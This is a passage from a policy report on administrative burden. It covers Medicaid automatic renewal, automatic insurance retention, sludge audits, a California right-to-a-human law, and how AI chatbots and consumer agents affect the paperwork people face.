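The size of the penalty is just as uncertain. The Chamber asked that fines not apply per customer or per call, and the final text does not define a violation either way. If 1,000 customers wait too long and each counts separately, the maximum fine is nearly $10 million. If the whole failure counts as one initial violation, it is $5,000, which is 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. A company deciding whether to hire more agents would reach opposite answers under the two readings. Because customers cannot sue, the company would also consider how busy the state's prosecutors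 are.

AB 1609 does not apply yet, so there is no evidence of compliance. AB 578 has been in force for 11 months, and a researcher could compare refunds and repeat contacts among delivery customers in California and neighbouring states. But the law introduced the right to contact and the right to a refund on the same day, so the comparison could not separate their effects. AB 1609's $500 million revenue threshold would allow a better test, because companies just above and just below it should otherwise be fairly similar. If a gap in service opened between them in 2027, the law would probably be the cause. The researcher would need the companies' service records, which neither group has to publish.

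### Who pays

The Chamber warns that customers will bear the costs, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of cost. One is wages, and companies will probably recover some of that expense through higher prices. Customers who were happy with the bot would then help pay for those who wanted a person.

Part of the cost of such a law may be money the company already owed. In the earlier invented example, a third of customers gave up refunds that the firm owed them. If a right to reach a human led all of them to claim, the firm would pay out about $13,333 more. The firm would record this as a cost of the law, but it would only be giving up money it had kept at its customers' expense. In Dukes and Zhu's model, more hassle also goes with higher prices, so a law that reduced hassle would not necessarily raise prices, although higher wages would push them up.

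The Chamber's letter doesn't estimate either of the two parts, and how they compare in a real company is unknown. A company could make an estimate by checking how many of the extra customers who reached an agent were owed something.

A firm with revenue of $400 million falls below AB 1609's revenue threshold, so it pays nothing under the bill, and its customers get no right to reach a person even if they spend an afternoon with its chatbot.

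## Ways to take the work back from individuals

A right to reach a human helps people who are stuck, but they still have to fill in forms and find payslips. Other remedies shift some of that work to the organisation or give people automated tools to do it.

### Renewal without a form

For more than a decade, American states have had to try to renew people's Medicaid coverage without asking them for anything. Before posting a form, the state checks whether wage records, tax data or files from other benefit programmes already show that the person qualifies. If they do, it extends the coverage and sends a confirmation letter. Officials call this an ex parte renewal. Some states complete under 25% of renewals this way and others over 75%, according to StateScoop's *States are racing to update their ‘ex parte’ Medicaid systems*.

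States resumed Medicaid renewals in 2023 after a three-year pause during the pandemic. That July, Pennsylvania renewed fewer than 5% of people automatically, while Oregon renewed 86%, Farrell writes in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements*. States with similar written rules had very different rates, which suggested that the software was at fault. Farrell was on a six-person U.S. Digital Service team that worked with eight states to fix it.

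In each state the team met with policy officials, programmers and contractors together to review how the software applied the renewal rules. They also followed groups of enrollees through the system to see where people dropped out. One mistake was multiplying a quarter's earnings by 12 instead of 4 to get annual income, which would make someone on $15,000 a year appear to earn $45,000. Other systems refused children because their parents did not qualify, or ignored food stamp records that the state was allowed to use. The fixes took four to six weeks to prepare.

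Herd, Giannella, Barofsky, Farrell and Moynihan later compared four of these states with others, using data from March 2023 to March 2024. Automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points and all renewals by 7.7, while denials for missing paperwork fell by 8.3, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Automatic Medicaid renewals increase coverage, reduce procedural denials, and administrative burden* (2025). So for every 100 people due for renewal, about 22 more were renewed automatically, but only about eight more kept their coverage. The other 14 or so would probably have returned the form in time, and they no longer had to.

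The team worked in states whose systems were doing badly, not in a random sample of states. Some might have improved anyway, though many improved within a month of the fixes. Farrell also helped evaluate his own team's work.

Estimates of the time saved are rougher. USDS's *Cutting red tape for Americans renewing health coverage and government workers* puts the saving at over two million hours of state workers' time in 2024. A case study from EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, gives about two million hours for staff and the public combined, from more than five million automatic renewals. That works out to about 24 minutes per renewal, which seems low, since Code for America estimated that Minnesota's caseworkers alone were spending 70 minutes on each case. Minnesota cut this to 11 minutes, partly by automating case selection and notices.

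### The people whom databases miss

Automatic renewal does little for people whose income isn't in any database. Wisconsin's system generally cannot automatically renew people with self-employment income or alimony, or those without a Social Security number on file, so they still get the form. A state can fill in what it knows so that people only have to correct mistakes, and federal rules require these prefilled forms for most Medicaid renewals. But prefilling helps only if people can overrule the data, unlike the Universal Credit claimant whose payslips officials would not consider.

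States can also remind people to renew their Medicaid coverage. In *Navigating Medicaid*, Myerson, Espeseth and Dague (2025) ran a randomised trial with 62,465 people in Wisconsin whose coverage the state could not renew automatically. Everyone received a text message or postcard offering free help, and some also received a recorded phone call. The call raised renewals by one percentage point. Texts worked as well as postcards and cost 9 cents instead of 38.

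The effect was small partly because at least 24% of the phone numbers and 20% of the addresses on file no longer belonged to the enrollee. The researchers could see this during the study, but legal concerns kept them from using what they found to correct the state's records. The call helped some groups far more than others. Among tribal members who received it, renewals rose by 7.9 points.

Fixing the software in the four states had a much larger effect than the reminders, but the two results are not directly comparable because Myerson and colleagues studied only people for whom automation had already failed, and all of them got at least one message.

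In July 2026, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2026) advised states to put automatic checks and outreach ahead of job support for people subject to Medicaid's new work requirement, because all but a few enrollees meet it or qualify for an exemption. Nebraska expected database checks to clear about three-quarters of the people affected, but Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) attributes growing coverage losses to red tape.

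Other changes make the task harder. Brooks and colleagues found that only 15 states use verified income from food stamp records to enrol people in Medicaid or renew their coverage. The 2025 budget law also delayed for ten years the enforcement of rules that would have given enrollees at least 30 days to answer a request at renewal, and 90 days to fix the problem if they lost coverage for not answering. The U.S. Digital Service no longer exists in the form that did this work, and Farrell and many of his colleagues have resigned.

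### An error in 29 states

Automatic renewal can also remove eligible people on a large scale. Children qualify for Medicaid at much higher family incomes than adults, so states must check each member of a household separately. In 2023 federal officials found that 29 states were checking the household as a whole. If a parent earned too much, the system could send the family a form even though the state's data showed that the child still qualified. If the family did not return the form, the child lost coverage.

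About 420,000 eligible people lost their insurance because of a software error, according to GAO's *Medicaid* (2024). The error affected far more people than a single caseworker's misunderstanding of the rule would have, but officials could also correct it for everyone once they found it. They restored the lost coverage retroactively, which pays old bills but does not help a child whose parents put off a doctor's visit in the meantime.

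GAO also reported that 26 states were not ready to run automatic checks for some groups, such as disabled people and those over 65, so a state might demand documents from them that it already had. GAO recommended that the federal government document and maintain the oversight that had caught these failures, and by January 2026 GAO was satisfied that the government had done so.

### A free plan instead of a cancellation

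An organisation can also change what happens when someone does nothing. McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner (2021), in *Can Automatic Retention Improve Health Insurance Market Outcomes?*, studied a subsidised insurance scheme that Massachusetts ran before the Affordable Care Act. People who stopped paying their monthly premium normally lost their insurance after a grace period of two or three months. The state instead moved those with incomes between 100% and 150% of the poverty line to a plan with no premium. They still owed the missed payments, and could return to their old plan if they paid within 60 days.

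The records did not show who had been moved, so McIntyre and colleagues inferred it from plan changes in the middle of the year. Members could rarely make such changes, yet 2.2% of this group did so each month, compared with 0.24% of people on slightly higher incomes, who had no free plan. From the difference, they estimated that the policy prevented about 14% of enrollees from losing coverage each year.

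Price explains only part of the lapses. One plan went from free to $3 a month at the start of 2013, and in the third month 24% of its members were moved out for not paying. Nearly all of them could presumably afford $3, so they more likely missed the letter or never got round to setting up a payment. Outside these yearly spikes, each extra $10 a month raised the monthly switching rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

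McIntyre and colleagues used a database of nearly all insurance in Massachusetts to check whether the state was paying for people who had found other insurance. They found duplicate coverage for 3.6% of people around the time of a switch, compared with 3.1% of enrollees overall. They could not tell how many people would have returned on their own without the policy. In the state's later insurance market, which lacked it, the vast majority of people who lost coverage for not paying had not returned within a year.

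Massachusetts had a similar policy for new members, assigning a free plan to approved applicants who had not chosen one. It suspended the policy in 2010 during a budget squeeze, and new enrolment fell by 33%, which Shepard and Wagner attribute to minor hassles. Nobody's eligibility had changed, but the state spent less because people missed a step, which Herd and Moynihan call "policymaking by other means".

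In *Automatic Health Insurance Policies and Coverage Outcomes*, McIntyre, Shepard and Wagner (2022) estimate that automatic enrolment costs the government at least 25% less per newly insured person than raising subsidies, because a higher subsidy also goes to people who are already insured. More than 95% of the people automatic enrolment covered had no other insurance. But the assigned plans evidently did not suit everyone, since 15% of the people moved to one for not paying switched again within three months.

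### How a sludge audit works

Many procedures have no default that would solve the problem, and their managers may not know how long they take. A sludge audit, an idea that NSW Government's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* credits to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is a way to find out. The Australian state of New South Wales has carried out more than 110. In outline, an audit goes like this:

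1. The team chooses one process, such as making a complaint, and lists every step a person takes, from looking for information to getting an answer.
2. It records how long each step takes and what it costs, including the waiting.
3. It rates how hard each step is, counting the mental effort and stress as well as the time.
4. It decides which steps have a good reason and changes or removes the others.
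5. It measures the process again.

The fourth step is the hardest to do objectively. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* defines sludge as unjustified friction, and staff may be attached to a check they designed. The paper, which draws on audits by 16 governments, recommends interviews, site visits and surveys to challenge staff's assumptions.

At Heritage NSW, which protects the state's historic places, the first audit covered the advice it gives councils on building applications. A fairly small technology change then cut processing time by 41 hours and freed two staff from manual work, according to a talk by acting executive director Elizabeth Owers in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*. Owers did not say whether the 41 hours were per application or in total. Applicants got faster answers, but nothing in her talk suggests they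 had fewer forms to fill in.

A later audit looked at how the public nominates places for the state's heritage register. A member of the agency's own staff tried the process and found it nearly impossible.

Some audits find problems that are cheap to fix. The OECD reports that in one audit, people recovering an online account were told to expect a 48-hour wait and gave up, when the real wait was under 30 minutes. In New South Wales, changes made after an audit raised the number of children attending key health checks by 24%. This is a better measure than hours saved because it counts children who would otherwise have missed the checks.

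The agencies that ran the audits reported these results themselves, generally without a comparison group. Agencies also volunteer, so the method is least likely to reach an organisation that saves money when people give up. Such an organisation could use the same measurements to find where an extra step would deter the most claimants.

### AI help for applicants

A person can get help from a language model without waiting for the organisation to change. Jo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explored this in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* with ten people who had been refused American food stamps at least once, all recruited from a Reddit forum about the programme. In an hour-long video interview, each participant read a sample refusal letter and questioned a chatbot, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had supplied with a state's policy manual.

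Participants liked how thoroughly the tool explained things and expected it to save them hours on hold. Some thought using it would be less embarrassing than asking a caseworker. One said, "you can ask questions all day long and it's not gonna care".

The chatbot also created work, and how much depended on whether the participant trusted it. Five accepted its answers without checking. Others wanted to confirm them on the official website or by ringing the benefits office, which was the call the chatbot was supposed to replace. One participant would not give it a case number without first asking whether that was safe, although they routinely emailed such details to caseworkers. Some feared that a machine would apply the rules more harshly than a person, even though this one only gave information.

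Trusting the chatbot saves effort but exposes users to its mistakes, and an applicant who acts on a wrong answer may lose the benefit. Jo and colleagues did not test how often the chatbot was right, so it is unclear whether the five people who did not check its answers were sensible to trust it. The manual was also from Indiana, so some answers might have been wrong for applicants in other states.

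None of the ten participants used the chatbot for a real application. Nine had a university or professional degree, and on average the ten rated their own digital skills at 4 out of 5. The study included few of the people who most often fail to complete paperwork.

Governments may offer such help themselves. Webb's *Using administrative burden to assess new feature ideas* describes how the British government's AI Studio uses the three kinds of cost as prompts for ideas. For example, it asks how an agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone as well as answering questions, could tell people about a benefit they have never heard of. Webb cites an estimate that people in Britain spend 15 billion hours a year on personal administration, or about 45 minutes a day per adult, which is close to the hour that Martin and colleagues estimated. He presents ideas for experiments and has no results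 yet.

Other tools write appeals and complaints. DoNotPay began in 2015 as a chatbot for contesting parking tickets and later advertised itself as a robot lawyer. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its output matched a lawyer's, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. Newer programs draft appeals against health insurers' refusals. There is little independent evidence on whether their letters succeed more often than letters people write themselves, but the programs could still help by getting more people to appeal.

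### When both sides use machines

In the earlier invented example, an insurer denied 10,000 claims, 3,000 of them wrongly, and only 20 people appealed. If a free tool led half of the 10,000 to appeal, regardless of merit, 1,500 of the 5,000 appeals would be justified. At half an hour per appeal, staff would need 2,500 hours to read them all, instead of 10.

The insurer might then deny fewer claims by mistake, since it could no longer count on keeping the money. Or it might use software to answer the appeals, or make them harder to send. Of the 5,000 people without the tool, another 1,500 have a good case. Anyone without the tool who writes a letter by hand does as much work as before and joins a much longer queue.

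The hassle in Dukes and Zhu's model would deter far fewer customers if they used AI agents, which can stay on hold all day with almost no effort from the user. Similarly, if agents fill in a long benefits form for most applicants, the form no longer separates those who need the money from those who don't, and mainly stops people who have no agent. Organisations that still want a hurdle have a reason to choose one that an agent cannot clear, such as a face scan or an office visit, which are hard for many disabled people.

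Websites also have reasons to keep agents out, including fraud and the loss of customers who would have seen their ads. Amazon won a preliminary injunction against Comet, a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity, but a federal appeals court overturned it in August 2026. According to *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a Legal 500 article by the law firm William Fry, the court held, on the evidence so far, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems under the federal anti-hacking law. The ruling makes it harder to treat a customer's agent as an intruder, but it does not require Amazon to make its site work for agents.

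The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act starts from a similar idea, that an agent acting on a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer. Article 26 sets rules for companies that offer consumers software able to make contracts for them. On first use, the consumer would choose among three settings and could change the choice at any time:

- confirm every contract
- confirm only some, for example those above a set price
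- let the agent act without asking

The consumer would keep the usual legal rights under every setting. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the setting. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy things without asking, while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking for confirmation. This protects people from biased advice, but it also leaves more checking to people who use a free agent because they cannot afford a subscription.

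The article excludes financial services, and its duties fall on the agent's provider, not on the shops the agent visits. It concerns making contracts, so it would do little for someone whose agent is disputing a refund. It also would not cover dealings with a benefits office, which is not a trader. Even for shopping, the rules would apply only a year after the final law takes effect.

Another problem is that agents need access to people's accounts to deal with public agencies. Some Universal Credit claimants have shared their passwords with relatives and advisers, and sharing one with an agent would give it control of the whole account.

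### Who pays and who benefits

The remedies differ in who takes over the work and who still has to do it.

| Remedy | Who pays | Who benefits most | Who still has the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic renewal | The state, for software and for the coverage people keep | People whose wages are on record, and caseworkers | The self-employed and people paid in cash |
| Automatic enrolment or retention | Taxpayers, through subsidies | People who would have missed a letter or a small payment | People with no free plan open to them |
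| Reminders | The agency or a non-profit, a few cents per message | People who only needed a prompt | Everyone reached, and those with old contact details |
| Sludge audit | The agency, in staff time | Users of the audited service, and its staff | Users of services that nobody audits |
| AI help | The user, a sponsor or advertisers | Confident users with a phone or computer | People without one, and anyone who has to check the answers |

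Automatic renewal appears to save staff time, but it can still cost a state money. Each time someone loses Medicaid and regains it, the programme spends up to $500, according to Public Health Post's *Medicaid Renewal and the Risks of Unenrollment*. But more than half of the people in its data who lost coverage at the renewal deadline were still without Medicaid a year later. If automatic renewal kept 100 such people enrolled, the state would save less than $25,000 on re-enrolment but would have to help pay for insurance for all 100. Massachusetts faced the same trade-off in 2010, when it stopped enrolling people automatically.
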